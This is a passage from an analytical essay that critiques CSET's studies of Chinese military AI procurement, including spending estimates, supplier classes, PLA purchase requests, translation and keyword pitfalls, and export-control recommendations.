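Only 22 of the 273 suppliers, or 8 percent, appeared on any of three US government lists that restrict exports to particular Chinese companies, restrict investment in them, or identify them as military. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* wrongly reported that only 22 were free of American export restrictions. The other 251 still faced limits on access to American technology, because the US government has banned arms sales to China since 1989 and normally refuses licences to send sensitive goods to known military users.

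Identifying the user is difficult. Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, which was on none of the lists, won a contract in August 2020 to supply CASC with intelligent sensor equipment. A business directory describes the company as a distributor of imported instruments, mainly from American and Japanese makers. CASC could plausibly have got foreign sensors through this middleman, but the directory entry doesn't show what was in that shipment.

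### Reading purchases through PLA writings

Contract titles seldom show why a buyer wants something, so Fedasiuk and colleagues inferred the reasons from suppliers' advertisements and from PLA writings of the kind CSET had studied in 2020.

This works well for some of the surveillance contracts. In remarks carried by PLA Daily in September 2019, Liu Linshan, a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, argued that battlefield awareness requires more than a military's own reconnaissance. It also needs "massive amounts of geographic information data", along with social, cultural and social media data. About a year later, the Strategic Support Force ordered a "geospatial information perception and intelligent analysis subsystem" and the multilingual text system in the table, and the Ground Force ordered two sets of data on foreign military equipment. The titles already show roughly what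 these products do, and Liu gives a sensible reason to want them. Nothing shows that the buyers had read Liu, or that anyone later combined the data as he recommended.

The purchases also lend some support to PLA authors' complaints that data is scarce. In the summer of 2020, the navy's Submarine Academy bought ship-tracking data in bulk from a commercial company, a remedy those authors propose.

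The match between military writings and purchases is much weaker for propaganda. In November 2020 the Strategic Support Force's Information Engineering University ordered an "internet public opinion AI clustering system" from an electronics wholesaler. "Harnessed Lightning" presents this as a sign that the PLA is exploring AI for disinformation, and quotes a professor at the National University of Defense Technology on how machines can collect and analyse information about an audience. But the quoted article appeared in March 2021, four months after the contract, so it can't have prompted the purchase. The wholesaler also advertised equipment that records which websites people visit and links their activity to their real names.

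A university could use that to watch its own students and staff. "Harnessed Lightning" also mentions KnowleSys, a maker of opinion-monitoring software that claims the Dalian Naval Academy as a customer. The company article it cites for this is about how naval colleges should handle public opinion on campus. The evidence fits domestic surveillance at least as well as foreign propaganda.

The Ground Force's $900,000 order for "drone swarm targets" in October 2020 is similarly ambiguous. In an endnote to this contract, "Harnessed Lightning" quotes a 2017 Chinese article on how swarms could carry out "targeted killing". But the contract's title could just as easily mean practice targets for air defence crews, in which case the Ground Force was learning to shoot swarms down.

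Translation can also cause errors. "Harnessed Lightning" describes a ship design institute's order for an "intelligent loss management system" and explains that the system would help commanders operate with fewer people after taking casualties. But the usual Chinese naval term for damage control is 损管, which a translator could render literally as "loss management". If the title of the purchase record uses that term, the system probably deals with fires and flooding. Anyone who reads Chinese can check the title in the data CSET released.

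Even the jobs of the people quoted can be uncertain. Shi Chunmin and Tan Xueping predicted in 2018 that the PLA would no longer need large stockpiles, because supplies would arrive where and when units needed them. "Harnessed Lightning" calls them logistics officers when it discusses maintenance contracts, but a later chapter cites the same article and calls them science and technology analysts. A logistics officer's prediction would be better evidence than an analyst's of how the PLA plans to use its smart ammunition packaging.

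### The $1.6 billion estimate

The spending estimate takes three steps:

- 343 AI contracts ÷ 18,354 public awards = 1.9 percent
- $209 billion official defence budget × 41 percent for equipment = about $86 billion
- 1.9 percent × $86 billion = about $1.6 billion a year

The serious problem with this calculation is that "Harnessed Lightning" applies the 1.9 percent, which is a share of contracts, to money. This only works if the average AI contract costs as much as the average equipment contract, including the contracts for warships and fighter jets that never appear in public notices. The calculation also combines a 2021 budget with the 41 percent figure from 2017, the last year for which China released it, but this isn't a serious problem.

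The prices don't support that. Of the 343 contracts, 205 listed a value, ranging from $1,300 for an alarm system to $3 million for a platform to manage drone data. The average was about $240,000 and the total about $49 million. (An endnote gives the total as 3.5 billion yuan, which is ten times too high.) If the other 138 contracts cost the same on average, all 343 were worth about $82 million, or roughly $120 million over a full year, which is one-thirteenth of the estimate.

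The estimate also depends heavily on whose contracts it includes. Most of the 18,354 awards came from companies and institutes, but the $86 billion is the PLA's equipment budget. Among the five service branches, 5 percent of public awards involved AI, and applying that share to the budget gives $4.3 billion.

Fedasiuk and colleagues call $1.6 billion a minimum. They reason that the PLA pays for much of its AI through research budgets, which purchases of finished equipment don't capture, and that the most expensive AI projects are probably secret. Both points show that the public contracts understate AI spending, but the contracts understate other spending too. A secret submarine, for example, costs a great deal, and most of the money goes on steel, engines and a reactor. If AI accounts for a smaller share of the hidden budget than of the public notices, the true figure could be below $1.6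 billion. The only minimum the data supports is the $49 million, and state-owned companies spent some of that.

"Harnessed Lightning" pairs its lower bound with an upper bound of $2.7 billion from an earlier CSET paper, *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019). Acharya and Arnold started with 308.8 billion yuan of Chinese government science spending in 2018 that had no published purpose. They assumed that all of it was military, which they thought highly unlikely, and that 60 percent went to research and development. They had no figures for AI's share of military research, so they used a range of 1 to 10 percent from civilian programmes. The top of that range gives $2.7 billion.

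Acharya and Arnold called any such estimate "extremely imprecise" and asked readers not to cite its component figures on their own. Even the civilian shares are disputed. For one large group of state research programmes, CSET had estimated AI's share at 3 to 13 percent, while the Science & Technology Policy Institute, a US research centre, estimated 0.7 percent. More importantly, the ceiling covers research and the floor covers purchases, so if both were right, it would make more sense to add them together than to treat them as two ends of one range.

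### Does China spend as much as the United States?

CSET described the PLA's spending on AI as "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military". To estimate U.S. spending, Fedasiuk and colleagues used analyses of the Pentagon's budget, which put spending on AI at between $800 million and $1.3 billion in 2020, with another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems.

The Chinese figure includes unmanned systems, which are the largest category in the data, so the fair comparison is with both American amounts combined, or $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. By that measure, the United States spends at least 50 percent more than the $1.6 billion estimated for China. Without the 121 vehicle contracts, the Chinese figure falls to about $1 billion by the paper's method. That is in the middle of the American range for AI alone, so the two countries spend about the same under this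 narrower definition. Price differences complicate both comparisons, since a dollar's worth of yuan buys more in China than a dollar does in America.

Counting contracts, as CSET did for China, makes American spending look much smaller too. TIME reported a Brookings Institution finding that the Pentagon had committed only $190 million to AI contracts in the period to August 2022, and $557 million in the period to August 2023. These figures cover different years and use different definitions, so they can't be compared directly with the $49 million, but they show how much spending estimates depend on the method. Before *Harnessed Lightning*, MIT Technology Review had used Acharya and Arnold's estimates to suggest that the United States could be outspending China on military AI. At most, this evidence shows that neither country was obviously spending ten times as much as the other.

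CSET later made a more careful comparison, using contracts instead of budgets. *U.S. and Chinese Military AI Purchases* (Konaev, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2023) examined what both militaries bought between April and November 2020, including services and research as well as equipment. It sorted each military's purchases into the same seven applications.

The two militaries had similar priorities, including vehicles and surveillance. Both bought mostly from small suppliers, with 249 vendors sharing 300 American contracts and 102 sharing 119 Chinese ones. Universities won 14 percent of the Chinese contracts but only 3 percent of the American ones. Neither military seemed to buy much AI for command and control, though CSET thought its data and methods might explain this. That seems likely, and it is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the 15 command contracts in the earlier study.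 CSET also warned that the pandemic had disrupted supply chains, so those eight months may not be typical.

For the same months, "Harnessed Lightning" counted 343 Chinese AI contracts and the new study counted 119, even though the new study covered more kinds of purchase. CSET's summary doesn't explain the difference, but the most likely reason is a stricter definition of AI. If 119 is the better count and the total number of awards is unchanged, the method behind the $1.6 billion estimate would give about $560 million.

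## What did the purchasing records of 2023 and 2024 add?

CSET's next two studies use a much larger set of PLA notices, from January 2023 to December 2024. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) uses award notices to identify who sells AI to the PLA. The awards show that state-owned companies take most of the money, while newer companies win more of the contracts. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses requests for proposal to identify what the PLA wants. These requests are far more detailed than anything in the 2020 data, but outsiders have almost no way to check them.

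### Who won the contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related goods and services. The buyer was usually the PLA and less often a state-owned defence firm. In all, 3,789 organizations bid and 1,560 won something. CSET looked closely at those that had won at least two contracts. It credited each subsidiary's contracts to its parent, which left 338 suppliers in three classes:

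- **State-owned enterprise:** a company that reports that the state owns it or that a state-owned enterprise oversees it.
- **Research institution:** a university or laboratory that no state-owned enterprise oversees.
- **Nontraditional vendor:** a company that reports no state ownership and no affiliation with a state-owned enterprise or research institution.

| | State-owned enterprises | Research institutions | Nontraditional vendors |
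|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 40 | 55 | 243 |
| Contracts | about 410 | 423 | 764 |
| Share of contracts | 26% | 26% | 48% |
| Value, where disclosed | $242.9 million | $43.4 million | $100.8 million |
| Share of disclosed value | 63% | 11% | 26% |
| Average disclosed value | $747,340 | $161,438 | $170,048 |

(The 410 is an estimate from CSET's average value and the proportion of contracts without a price.)

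The 40 state-owned enterprises averaged about ten contracts each, and the nontraditional vendors about three. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation won 90, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, 92. iFlytek Digital was the only nontraditional vendor to win at least 20, and its sales to the PLA included speech-processing and translation software.

CSET concedes that many of the 243 "nontraditional" companies almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The classification depends on what companies report about themselves, so a firm that doesn't disclose a state shareholder is counted as nontraditional. Sichuan Tengden is in this group even though a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it and the governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested heavily in it. It sold the TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, one of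 the first known cases of a company outside the state-owned firms supplying a complete weapon system.

The universities may matter more to foreign research partners. CSET checked 51 of them against a risk tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Fourteen had a "medium" or "low" risk rating, and eight were not in the tracker. East China Normal University, rated "low", won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

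Some contracts relate to the PLA authors' complaint that AI is hard to test. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract to build an environment for verifying reinforcement learning systems, and Tsinghua won one for software that generates virtual targets to challenge a drone's AI. So the PLA is spending some money on this problem, though a few contract titles don't show how much.

CSET also concludes that the PLA "significantly expanded" its purchases. The number of AI awards made between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. That is a 20 percent increase, though CSET reports it as 16 percent. The awards' disclosed value rose 12.5 percent, to $183.2 million. The PLA may have bought more AI, but it may also have published more of its notices or used fashionable words in more of their titles.

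CSET's inference that state-owned firms face real competition is weaker. It is based on the finding that all three classes won between 61 and 63 percent of the contracts they bid on. But the sample contains only organizations that won at least twice, which inflates success rates. The notices also list at most three bidders, so many losing bids are missing from the data.

### Why the two supplier studies seem to disagree

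"Harnessed Lightning" emphasized young private suppliers, while the 2025 study puts established defence organizations in the lead. Most of this contrast comes from what each study counted. The established organizations lead only in contracts per supplier and in contract value, and the two studies' supplier counts are largely similar. In the 2020 data, 61 percent of suppliers were private, and about 40 percent were both private and founded since 2010. In the newer data, 72 percent of the 338 suppliers are nontraditional vendors, and just under half are both nontraditional and founded after 2010.

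Crediting contracts to parent organizations also raises the conglomerates' totals. China Electronics Technology Group won about 3 percent of all awards in 2023 and 2024. The same share of the 2020 contracts would have been about ten, but no supplier in the 2020 data won more than four. Either "Harnessed Lightning" counted the group's many institutes separately, or the group has become a much bigger seller of AI since 2020.

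The samples differ in other ways. The 2025 study left out 1,222 organizations that won only once, many of them presumably small companies. It included services and research, which universities sell, while "Harnessed Lightning" covered equipment. State-owned firms did more of the buying in 2020, when the rocket maker CASC was the largest single customer. A conglomerate that needs sensors or software may well buy them from a small company. Because of these differences, the two studies can't show whether the PLA's supplier base changed in those three years.

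### What the PLA asked for

The 2026 study draws on more than 9,000 requests. CSET found them with Chinese keywords and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, which also translated them into English. Analysts then read a large subset, consulting the original Chinese. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests about robots, vehicles and chips for later reports.

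Many requests are for decision support systems. Some would collect news, social media and business data to forecast unrest or political tension. Others would help officers coordinate forces, and one would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues link the PLA's interest in these systems to its distrust of its own officers' judgement.

For use at sea, the PLA wants software that recognizes submarines from sonar and combines data from many sensors to track ships. It also wants models of tides, salinity, water temperature and background noise. The models would help it hunt American submarines, but any navy also needs them for safe navigation. CSET assumes a military or security purpose because the buyer is the PLA. Its space requests include algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit, orientation and probable capabilities.

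The requests on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, are unusually explicit. One describes a searchable library of source material in at least ten languages that operators could use to replace faces in videos and generate new scenes. Another is for four detection models and three test datasets. A third is for portable deepfake equipment to be used in Tibet.

Much of the surveillance equipment, such as cameras that recognize masked faces and systems that track vehicles, was meant for guarding bases. Other requests were for tools to search phones for signs of gambling or scan thousands of people's social media accounts. CSET acknowledges that the targets may well be the PLA's own personnel, so these requests are poor evidence of plans to watch foreigners.

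Many of the requests have small budgets and give the supplier only three to six months. CSET infers that the PLA is experimenting and expects some projects to fail. That is plausible, but small budgets and short deadlines are also consistent with ordinary software purchases. CSET chose not to count requests by task or technique, because many were vague or covered several at once. Readers therefore can't convert "many" and "several" in its findings into percentages.

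### What a request proves, and what an award proves

Requests are better evidence of the PLA's intentions than award notices are. A request can list functions, accuracy requirements and deadlines, and it shows what the PLA wanted even if no company could supply it. An award notice often has little more than a title, a winner and a price. The notice for iFlytek Digital's contract for "a certain" decision support system, for example, gives no idea what decisions the system would support. But the award does show that a supplier offered to do the work and that the buyer accepted, which a request, such as the one for a deepfake library, does not.

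CSET has not matched the 9,000 requests to the 2,857 awards, so dividing awards by requests would not give a success rate. The request data includes announcements of future purchases, price inquiries and open tenders, and one project could generate all three.

Even a company that wins a contract may have made false promises in its bid, as Charles Sun points out in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (The Diplomat, March 2026, reproduced on the website QOSHE). His example is Shanxi 100 Trust, a company with 266 employees and clearance for classified projects. It had won some of the PLA's largest contracts to install models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. On February 8, 2026, the PLA banned it from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding materials.

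Sun concludes that procurement volume is "a poor proxy for capability depth". He is right, and his alternatives (repeat awards, hiring and verified deliveries) would be better measures. But one penalty isn't enough to establish how common fraud is, and it is also evidence that the PLA catches some of it. Sun goes too far when he cites CSET's supplier count and writes that private firms "are doing most of the delivering". Award notices don't record deliveries, and state-owned enterprises won 63 percent of the disclosed value among CSET's repeat winners.

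### What outsiders can check

CSET released the 343 contracts behind "Harnessed Lightning". The 2025 study prints its keyword lists and the Chinese titles of many contracts, so anyone with copies of the notices can search for them. The 2026 study quotes its requests in English and omits the citations, because the requests are no longer online and CSET considers them sensitive. Readers with questions have to contact the authors. CSET does not say who took the requests down or why. A request has little use after its deadline, so their disappearance alone doesn't prove censorship.

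There is better evidence that China has restricted other records. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing had limited foreign access to Chinese data partly because American research had alarmed officials. Bloomberg, relaying the report, named CSET as a source of that research. The restricted databases included company registrations, patents, academic journals and procurement documents, according to a summary by investingLive. CSET confirmed that it was notified in March 2023 of changes to its access to the CNKI database.

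The restrictions evidently didn't block all access, since CSET obtained thousands of PLA notices from the following months. In an opinion article for TIME, CSET staff argued that closing the records would hurt China, because it would deprive careful analysts of evidence without hindering people who exaggerate the threat. The argument is sound, although CSET staff have an obvious interest in making it. The 2020 study of PLA journals, for instance, showed that Chinese authors overestimated American weapons, and American analysts without records could make the same mistake about China.

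Other researchers can partly make up for the missing citations by collecting notices. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months in which buyers requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. These documents support CSET's general picture, but not its individual quotations.

### Errors from machine translation and keywords

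CSET checked a subset of the machine translations by hand but published no error rate. Its analysts did notice some possible confusions. In a footnote, for example, they confirm that "multi-model" is correct in one quotation, where a reader might think it a mistake for "multimodal".

The most consequential ambiguous term is 目标, which can mean a target, an object or a goal. CSET's 2025 keyword list translates 目标检测 as "object detection", the usual term in computer vision. The 2026 study translates it as "target detection", but warns in its section on space that the phrase may refer to ordinary surveillance. That warning should apply more widely, because CSET used explicit mentions of a "target" to help separate targeting requests from surveillance requests. Since the Chinese is itself ambiguous, checking the original doesn't settle which meaning was intended, and a request for a camera system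 could be misread as a request for part of a weapon.

CSET had similar trouble with the word "algorithm." In the shorter space-related requests, it often couldn't tell whether the word meant AI or just the mathematics of orbits, and it included the doubtful cases.

The keywords can also mislead. The list translates 自主 as "autonomous", but the word also appears in 自主可控, a stock phrase for technology that China makes and controls itself, so a title about domestic office software could match. 靶机, which the list calls a "target machine", is a drone for gunners to shoot at. A separate list of words that mark a title as unrelated to AI includes 靶场, a firing range, but the same characters appear in 网络靶场, a cyber range where people practise attacking and defending networks. A person decided when the keywords and the model disagreed, so CSET will have caught many of these errors, but nobody reviewed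 the cases where both made the same mistake.

### Export controls, talks and faster buying

CSET's most contested recommendation is to keep advanced American chips from China. In April 2026, as Congress prepared to discuss new restrictions, McFaul and Bresnick argued in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that such chips help the PLA, which buys them directly and also uses Chinese models that companies trained on them. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to help model infrared and electromagnetic signatures. CSET has found hundreds of requests made from 2023 to 2026 for advanced American-designed hardware.

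Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. A Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025) includes a related objection that restricted chips would be a "nonstarter" for military use without software, support or maintenance. The purchasing requests show that the PLA wants these chips, but not that it received them, and McFaul and Bresnick admit that they can't assess the scale of use. Their argument about models is stronger, since a military that adopts commercial AI will benefit when that AI improves. But export controls can only slow the development of future models, because the PLA can already download DeepSeek's existing ones.

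Sun adds that export controls push private companies towards Huawei's chips, and so towards the state and military work. His evidence is mainly how such companies advertise, which only weakly supports a causal claim. He argues more convincingly that a small firm can escape a blacklist by closing and registering again under another name. Most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in CSET's data were not under US sanctions, but CSET opposes blanket bans on research with Chinese universities because they could also harm American science.

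CSET also recommends talks with China about decision support systems, because commanders who rely on them too much might misread a crisis. It doesn't expect a binding agreement. The requests don't show that any commander relies on such software yet, but talks take little effort, and it would be better to hold them before one does.

Because of the short deadlines, CSET urges the Pentagon to buy faster. Its analysts repeated the argument in Foreign Affairs in March 2026, writing that American defence buying had long "moved at a glacial pace", as the Ukrainian site Hvylya reported. This recommendation is the weakest of CSET's, because the 2026 study has no matching American data and a six-month software project is a poor comparison for a major weapons programme. An employee of a leading Chinese technology company has also complained of long military procurement cycles, according to Observatorio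 Global UDLAP's summary of an August 2026 South China Morning Post article. The short deadlines and the complaint could both be true if the PLA chooses suppliers slowly and then demands quick delivery. Many requests also require companies to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out start-ups.

Congress has begun to use the same kind of evidence. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI models, which warns that American businesses already use them widely. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) says the report cites a July 10 notice in which the PLA sought DeepSeek for a cyber range, with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". CSET had quoted the same two phrases from a March 2025 request by a unit in Anhui Province. The two notices may be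 for one project, in which case a tally of notices would count it twice. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

CSET has promised further studies of the PLA's requests for language models, computing power and drones.
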